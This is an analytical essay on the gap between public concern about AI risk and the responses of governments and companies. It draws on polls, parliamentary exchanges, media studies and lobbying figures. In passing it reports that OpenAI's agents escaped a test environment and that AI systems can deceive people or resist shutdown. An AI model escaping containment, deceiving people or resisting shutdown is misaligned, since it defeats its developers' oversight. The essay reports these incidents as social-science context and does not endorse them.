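The British public and government have both responded to very similar proposals. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports the results of a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a non-profit focused on AI risk. In the survey, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Three-quarters would ban AI that can escape its environment, 63% would ban AI that can make itself more powerful, and 60% would ban "smarter-than-human" AI altogether.

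Agreement bias may account for some of this support. If one in five respondents agreed to any proposal, support among the rest would be 84% for proof of safety and 50% for outlawing smarter-than-human AI. The evidence that the British want compulsory safety checks is therefore stronger than the evidence that most of them want a ban.

A year later, members of the House of Lords asked the government for similar measures. Control AI helped the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax prepare his speech of 8 January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that he called on the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it.

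Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted much of the concern. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and said that some experts expect AGI by 2030. "The true danger is not overthinking this now; it is failing to think enough," he said. But he did not respond directly to any of the three demands, and never used the word "extinction". He said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, with a medical regulator supervising AI in medicine and a financial regulator supervising it in banking. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, according to Parallel Parliament.

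Loss of control over a model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it, before any bank or hospital has bought it. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies by January 2026. But when Perrigo described the institute a year earlier, it had no power to make a company change a model or to stop its release.

On 26 January another peer reminded the government of its election promise of "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation. The minister answered that the government did not speculate about future legislation. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* also records a question about the effect of superintelligence on jobs. The minister's reply was about research on the limits of human control and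 did not mention jobs.

Three days later Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The technology minister Baroness Lloyd said that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and that one of the institute's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control. The government was putting £15 million into a fund for alignment research and over £500 million into a unit that supports British AI companies. These figures do not include the institute's own budget. She said that making Britain a global leader in AI would keep it "safest of all". Her reply, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), did not directly answer the question about a moratorium. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described it as a dismissal.

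Baroness Lloyd also mentioned that Britain helped draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that on 3 February Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify it and so accept binding duties. The government said that day that it would legislate "where necessary". In June a peer still described the government's approach as largely voluntary and "wait-and-see", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*.

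### Less concern or weaker remedies?

The public and the American and British governments differ mainly over what to do about loss of control. Trump's accord and the ministers' replies both treat the danger as real, but neither creates a duty that a court could enforce. Polls may exaggerate this difference, since respondents who support a safety law don't have to pay for it or say how it would work. But Americans supported compulsory standards even when Quinnipiac reminded them that AI development would be slower.

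Officials say much less about extinction specifically. None of the four summit statements mentions it, and Lord Leong left it out of his reply though Lord Fairfax had asked about it directly. A minister may reasonably prefer "loss of control" because it describes something scientists can test for. But someone who worries about human survival, as most Americans say they do, could read many of these official texts without learning that any government had considered the danger.

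Governments talk about jobs, as the public does, but they describe the issue differently. Legislators mention work increasingly often, and state committees covered it about as often as researchers did. But most official proposals would help companies adopt AI or help workers adapt to it. Many voters may want that too, but most Americans also want the government to protect workers. Only about a fifth of the proposals in the 33 parliaments would regulate or restrict how employers use AI.

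## How far do knowledge, news and trust explain public concern?

Americans who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it than those who say they know hardly anything, so ignorance can explain only a small part of public concern. In randomised experiments, frightening headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The warnings of September 2026 barely changed answers to general questions about AI. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and people on low incomes expect less good from AI than people on high incomes. The evidence on knowledge, trust and expected gains is correlational.

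### Do people worry because they know too little?

The deficit model is the view that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it. If it is correct, concern should fall as knowledge rises, and better explanations should bring the public's views closer to those of experts. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey held something like this view. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture, particularly Hollywood, for distracting the public from what AI can currently do.

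In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults how much they felt they knew about AI.

| | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 14% | 31% | 34% | 19% |
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
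| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |

Strong concern rises with knowledge, from 31% in the least knowledgeable group to 50% in the most knowledgeable, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the margins of error for these two groups are roughly 8 or 9 points. The model fits excitement better, because people who know hardly anything about AI are much less excited about it. Knowledge seems to go with both more concern and more excitement, as it does among AI scientists.

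These people rated their own knowledge, and some surely overrated it. Gen Z adults were nearly four times as likely as baby boomers to claim a great deal of knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also scored respondents' knowledge. High scorers were more sceptical of advanced AI than low scorers and supported regulation more strongly. People who used AI often, worked in technology or described themselves as experts held views closer to the low scorers'. A pollster can therefore get different results for "informed" people depending on whether the survey tests knowledge or asks people to rate their own.

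The relationship between experience with AI and worry also depends on what people are asked about. When YouGov asked about possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. A late-2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* found this concern among 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% of all adults. But YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, compared with 47% of all Americans.

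Changes over time are a further problem for the deficit model. Trend figures in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that 47% of Americans felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI in April 2025, and 45% did in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Self-rated knowledge hardly changed, so it can't explain the 11-point rise. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. The deficit model could explain the fall but not the later rise.

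### Why sociologists of science reject the deficit model

Sociologists who criticise the model mainly object that it treats distrust as a mistake that facts will correct, when people may have good reasons for their distrust. They don't usually claim that knowledge is irrelevant. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who know more about science are slightly more favourable towards it.

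Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, is the classic example. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident landed on the farmers' hills, government scientists restricted sheep sales. They expected the contamination to fall within weeks, but it lasted for years. They had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but the soils on the hills were acid and peaty. They had also ignored what the farmers knew about local grazing. The farmers came to distrust official advice because of the scientists' record, so teaching them nuclear physics would not have restored their trust.

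With AI too, a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on an algorithm may know nothing about neural networks but more than most AI researchers about how that software affects the people it schedules. Experts and the public are also equally concerned about biased decisions and almost equally concerned about inaccurate information, so on these risks there is little or no gap for public ignorance to explain.

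Giving the public information it seems to lack might increase concern. The public expects slower progress in AI than experts do, so people who adopted the experts' view might well become more worried about a major disaster. But the public is more pessimistic than researchers about extinction, so information could reduce that concern.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different account of why experts and laypeople disagree about risk. In work he summarised in *Science* in 1987, groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while a panel of 15 risk experts put it 20th. The experts put X-rays seventh, and the League members put them 22nd.

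The experts' risk rankings closely followed expected deaths per year. Slovic and his colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were broadly similar to the experts', but that laypeople's judgments of risk also followed other features of each hazard. One group of features, which Slovic called dread, includes lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other group, the unknown, includes whether the harms are new, delayed or hard to observe. Dread was more closely linked to perceived risk and to the desire for strict regulation.

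AI has many of these features. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones. In the same survey, 59.4% thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. These answers fit Slovic's account, which would also help explain why so many people want AI to stay under human control even though few name it as the country's main problem.

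However, unfamiliar dangers don't necessarily seem more likely. In YouGov's poll on extinction, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 67% said the same about world war, compared with 44% for AI. Nuclear weapons are just as dreadful as rogue AI, but they are more familiar because people have seen their effects.

Slovic also argued that an accident can cause alarm far beyond its direct damage if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it badly harmed the American nuclear industry. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 might have had a similar effect on opinion, but so many other warnings followed that polls can't separate its effect from theirs.

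Slovic's account explains differences between hazards better than differences between people. His critic Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the close fit in such studies comes partly from averaging a group's answers, and that the same features predict an individual's judgment much less well. The AI polls are even weaker evidence because respondents don't rate AI and dozens of other hazards on the same scales.

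### Which risks the press covers

News could make people more worried, or it could affect which risks they worry about. Researchers call the second effect agenda setting. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used a language model to find articles that described effects of AI, then sorted the negative effects into the categories of the MIT list of AI risks.

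Socioeconomic and environmental risks, including job losses, were the most common overall, though less so in India and Israel. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about misuse and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm. The sample leaves out much of the paywalled press, because the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified.

The press gave less attention to risks from people's interaction with AI, the MIT category that covers overreliance and loss of human autonomy. Yet Americans who rated AI's risks as high most often cited the weakening of human abilities and connections as the reason. Agenda setting can't easily explain this concern. People may have noticed the problem in their own families, schools and workplaces.

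Extinction also made up little of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential threats accounted for at most 9.0% of the coverage of AI risks in any of six world regions, with the highest share in Europe and the Middle East. A few prominent stories may still reach many people, and the figure predates the headlines of 2026.

American news about AI is more negative than news elsewhere, but American news is also more negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 mainly about other subjects, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified the moral of each story and whether its tone was negative. North American stories about AI more often had morals about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress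 and cooperation.

| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Mainly about other things | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists were less negative about AI than about other subjects. North America and the other regions differed by 15.1 percentage points in how often AI stories carried a cautionary moral, and by 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the difference, because an author's worry about AI can itself make an article's tone negative. The comparison with other news avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

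This could help explain why Americans are more concerned about AI than Indians, for example. But North America and India differ in many other ways, and English-language newspapers in China and India reach only part of the population.

Studies of AI news count topics more often than they count the people journalists quote. An exception is a 2018 Reuters Institute report by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, which covered six British news outlets. About a third of the sources in the articles came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and most of the articles were about companies' products and announcements. The report came out four years before ChatGPT, and the warnings of 2026 may have changed who reporters quote, although many of those warnings also came from people at AI companies.

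### What extinction headlines do to readers

Content studies can't show whether articles change anyone's mind. Experiments can, because researchers decide at random who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from present harms. (Some critics add that this serves AI companies, a claim for the next section.)

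Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

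Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The values in the last column are corrected for the large number of tests, and those below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
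|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
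| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of existential harm. The effect was +0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their answers.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, so there is little sign of distraction. The exception, the May result for impact, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June with a larger American sample. The June estimate has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any decline is likely to be small on a ten-point scale. Half of the May participants were British, so people in Britain may react differently.

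Participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. They may not have pictured extinction literally, or the scale may not have let them rate it above other very bad outcomes.

The experiments are good evidence about how individuals respond immediately after reading. They do not test whether extinction warnings take parliamentary time, newspaper space or research money away from present harms. Individuals can worry about both more easily than institutions can divide limited time and resources between them.

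### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

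Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their own experience, but their test did not examine any of these explanations. The results are a problem for a simple reading of Slovic, since extinction is about as dreadful as a hazard can be. Weapons of mass destruction are also dreadful but more familiar, and they did better, which favours the explanation based on experience.

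Because people had to choose between messages, the scores are relative. A theme can come last and still persuade many people, and without a control group the test can't show how much any message raised the willingness to act. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people said they cared about jobs but rarely connected the subject with political action, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Most of the team work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and the team wanted to find messages that mobilise the public.

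A longer and more personal argument about extinction may affect concern more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares then took questions. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

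Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports the results by how much people had previously heard about such arguments:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
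|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers rose most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that information calms people. But they had heard mainly one side's case, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction from AI. The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. The decline among experts is based on only two people.

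### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026, news of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate and the calls for a slowdown reached most of the American public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down. If alarming news strongly affects general opinion about AI, polls should have shown a change.

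Public concern about AI changed very little in two polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. That was the highest figure since the series began in March, but the three-point rise is within the margin of error of about four points for comparing two polls of this size. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in late September.

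Neither question is about extinction, though. Someone who becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone in ten years may still find it useful at work and give the same answer as before. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also had a clearer effect on beliefs about existential harm than on anything else.

Answers to questions that do mention the end of humanity have changed more, but not always in the same direction. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In November, 43% told YouGov the same, although the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit had both been in the news since April. The survey from late 2024 found 36%. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned in YouGov's polls rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives.

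The rise among liberals is the largest shift on extinction in these polls, but it can't be attributed to September alone because it could have happened at any point in the three years between the readings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar political divide later that month, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the warnings made Democrats more worried and Republicans less so, a national average could hide much of the effect.

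General opinion had already changed more in the year before the warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac University polls, and the share of workers concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The share of people expecting more harm in daily life rose 11 points, partly because people made up their minds, as the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The September headlines did not cause this slow change. Worry about work is a more plausible cause, but the polls can't confirm it.

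### Distrust of the companies

In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of Americans did not have much trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Distrust was lower in the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed in June 2025 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), where 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did.

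In a March Quinnipiac poll, 47% of Americans said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, 5% said they did, and 46% said they did not know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Most of this difference arises because the less knowledgeable group more often answered "don't know". Among people who gave a view, at least 85% in every knowledge group felt unrepresented.

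Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Distrust of companies could have made people more afraid of their products, fear of the products could have reduced trust in the companies, or bad news about jobs could have caused both.

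In Pew's 2024 survey, AI experts had almost as little confidence in companies as the public did, yet they were three times as likely to expect personal benefits from AI. Distrust of companies is therefore not enough to make someone pessimistic about AI, and it explains little of the gap between experts and the public. Distrust probably has more influence on what people want done, because someone who doubts that companies will behave responsibly has a reason to want compulsory rules whatever the size of the risk.

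### Who expects to gain

Expected gains differ much more between experts and the public, and also between rich and poor. These are the results by household income from the March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll:

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% |
| Expect more harm than good | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
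| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
| Workers who use AI in their job | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% |
| Workers concerned about their job becoming obsolete | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% |

Americans in the richest households are twice as likely as those in the poorest to expect more good than harm from AI. They are also much more likely to use AI at work, where they may have seen it save them time. Worry about one's own job differs far less across the first three income groups, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

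A comparison of types of work supports the same conclusion. Blue-collar workers were less likely than white-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete (22% compared with 32%), but more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life (59% compared with 50%). Blue-collar workers may see less to gain from AI, which only 18% of them use at work, compared with 49% of white-collar workers.

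TechRadar reports that 64% of Americans felt AI would not benefit everybody, while 8% thought it very likely to do so. Respondents expected large technology companies and highly skilled workers to benefit. YouGov (2026) found in May that young adults were more likely than older people to expect economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

Income and other demographic traits still predict little about how concerned any one person is about AI. Clearer Thinking, a website that studies psychology and decision-making, found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Only spirituality and being a woman had a noticeable link to concern, and both links were weak.

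People's views of AI seem to depend more on what they expect it to do than on their age or party. CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow either, but that people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects. Expecting job losses may cause this wider pessimism, but people who already dislike AI may also be more likely to believe that it will take jobs.

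## How far do institutional incentives explain the gap?

Commercial interest explains much of what AI companies leave out of their official documents, but it does not explain why their leaders warn of catastrophe. Governments write mostly about what their ministries exist to promote. In Britain, over 100 parliamentarians have backed a statement that mentions extinction, although their staff had predicted that none would. There is little evidence for the opposite complaint, that extinction draws official attention away from present harms.

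| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Companies play down harms that are costly to fix and lobby against binding rules |
| Mandate | Each body writes about the task it has, and changes the subject when its task changes |
| Standards of evidence | Documented harms get more space than harms nobody has yet observed |
| Fear of seeming extreme | People worry more in private than in public, and speak up once others have |
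| Distraction | The more officials discuss extinction, the less they discuss present harms |

### What AI companies and investors spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, which the other two companies do not use. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

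Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on child safety, export controls and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. That protection could help rivals agree to slow down, as their leaders say they want, or protect agreements that benefit only the companies. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, so lobbying may have risen because regulation looked more likely.

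Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups behind it say what they want. Most of them are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favours faster AI development and uniform national rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that it did not use the money for elections.

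By 20 October, groups that want stronger AI safeguards had spent about $39 million on candidates and Leading the Future's network about $34 million, according to the broadcaster CNBC's count from official filings, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. These figures do not support what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Total donations are more one-sided. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans. But donors also give to a party for reasons unrelated to AI.

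The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%. On these figures, his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, although Miller and colleagues describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers".

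Both networks then largely withdrew. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general election races, and Sledge quotes campaign finance observers who think the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. A group linked to Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina in the final weeks, and she lost. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so her defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI.

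Legislators may still avoid offending an industry that can spend $8 million against one candidate, even if they share their voters' concerns. In CNBC's survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. To show that money keeps legislators from acting on voters' concerns, one would need to find some who changed their position after receiving it, or after seeing what happened to Bores.

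In Britain, companies clearly have more access to ministers than other groups do. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 meetings about AI with ministers at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, about five a week. They found 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside the industry. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 28 out of 314 would give a ratio of about ten to one, but the imbalance is large either way. Ministers therefore hear far more often from people who sell AI than from people who worry about it, though this does not prove undue influence, because ministers have to meet the companies they might regulate.

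Commercial interest explains the gaps in company documents best. Much of what AI companies sell is a way to save labour, so promising to act on unemployment could limit their sales. OpenAI's safety framework makes no such promise. Commercial interest explains Anthropic's support for tighter rules less well. A large company can afford audits that would burden a smaller rival, but Anthropic would also have to obey the rules.

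### Ministries with a job to do

National AI strategies tend to reflect the aims of the governments that write them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Its own brief survey finds that Brazil's strategy is about modernising the economy, Russia's about independence from Western platforms, and China's about national development and social stability. An executive order from President Trump's second term describes AI as a field in which America must keep its global lead. African governments also present AI mainly as a means of development.

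This fits the mandate explanation, but a government may choose growth as its theme because voters want it. A change of mandate is a better test. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. If mandate decides content, bias should have disappeared from the institute's work, but Oldenburg and Papyshev still counted it among the topics that year, alongside misuse and loss of control. Either the change took time or staff have some freedom to interpret their task.

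Institutions' mandates also don't explain why governments chose these tasks. A summit's mandate can explain why the same countries warned of catastrophe at a summit on safety and not at one on AI's benefits, but not why they stopped holding summits on safety.

### Harms that someone can document

Officials have to defend their decisions to courts, auditors and opponents, which is easier when those decisions address harm that has already happened. Oldenburg and Papyshev think governments should focus even more on such harm. They want policymakers to collect cases of it, test rules on a small scale and revise them, and treat disaster scenarios as hypotheses rather than the main basis for policy.

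Oldenburg and Papyshev also discuss the objection that a catastrophe may not be observable until it is too late. They answer by comparing AI with nuclear power, where the American regulator has tightened its rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and also models accidents that have never happened. But people could learn from the accidents that did happen because most people survived them. An AI system that had permanently escaped human control might leave no chance to correct the mistake, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that the comparison may not hold.

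Reports by US state committees fit this explanation well. Most mentioned discrimination, which has a long record, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Company safety frameworks do not fit it. OpenAI's framework covers mass-casualty attacks of a kind that nobody has yet carried out with AI, but not biased decisions. California's legislation does not fit either, because legislators included loss of control in a 2025 law before OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

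After that escape, officials had a documented case of AI acting against its developer's wishes. Two months later, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Recorded incidents may make a subject easier for officials to discuss, but the accord also followed weeks of public warnings from AI companies' own staff.

### Who is willing to say "extinction"?

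Some people may keep quiet about extinction because they fear ridicule. Control AI, the non-profit that helped prepare a House of Lords speech on superintelligence, carried out a rough test of this. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. The audiences were members of the House of Commons (42%), the House of Lords (35%) and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures (22%). In 14 of the briefings, only their staff attended.

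Control AI asked each politician to support a short statement. It first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Staff and MPs who were shown the text told Control AI, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

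By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. The first ten were the hardest to win over, because they had no colleagues to point to and the risk to their reputations seemed greater. Recruitment was steady up to about 40 or 50, then became easier as supporters introduced Control AI to others. García Martínez also credits outside events, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes, with making politicians more receptive. The campaign later contributed to two debates in the Lords.

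Fear of standing out would produce this pattern, since each signature makes the next one safer. Ignorance would too, if politicians learn about a subject from colleagues. Many of the politicians García Martínez met were surprised to hear that AI systems can deceive people or resist being shut down without being programmed to.

The originator of Control AI's strategy thinks the main obstacle was that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. On this account, it was difficult to get politicians' attention and find something for them to do, but easy to persuade them to care. The originator also accuses AI safety organisations of avoiding the subject. Many experts had apparently advised the group to talk about current issues, because they thought politicians would not take extinction seriously. The originator attributes this caution to a wish to look respectable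 and to the close ties between safety researchers and AI companies.

One critic replied that only 35 of the 112 supporters at that point were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons, which was probably not very impressive. A motion on another AI issue had attracted 33 MPs. The critic looked up five of the signatories at random and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found nothing about AI, or only something about deepfakes or data centres. The speech drew heavily on experiments by a testing organisation, the sort of work the originator considers a way of avoiding the subject. Another reader said that signing a vague statement is much easier than passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

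The critics are right that signing is easy. The statement's wording makes it easier, because a signatory agrees only that other people have warned of extinction. Someone who thinks the warning is exaggerated could sign to support regulation. But the low share of MPs who signed does not show that the rest were unwilling. The briefings reached about 59 MPs or their offices, so more than 90% of the Commons had not received one. The originator's narrower claim, that the experts were wrong to think politicians would refuse to discuss extinction, has good support.

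There is much less evidence that safety organisations avoid the subject. Most of it comes from the originator's memories of private advice, and nobody appears to have counted how often think tanks mention extinction in what they send to politicians.

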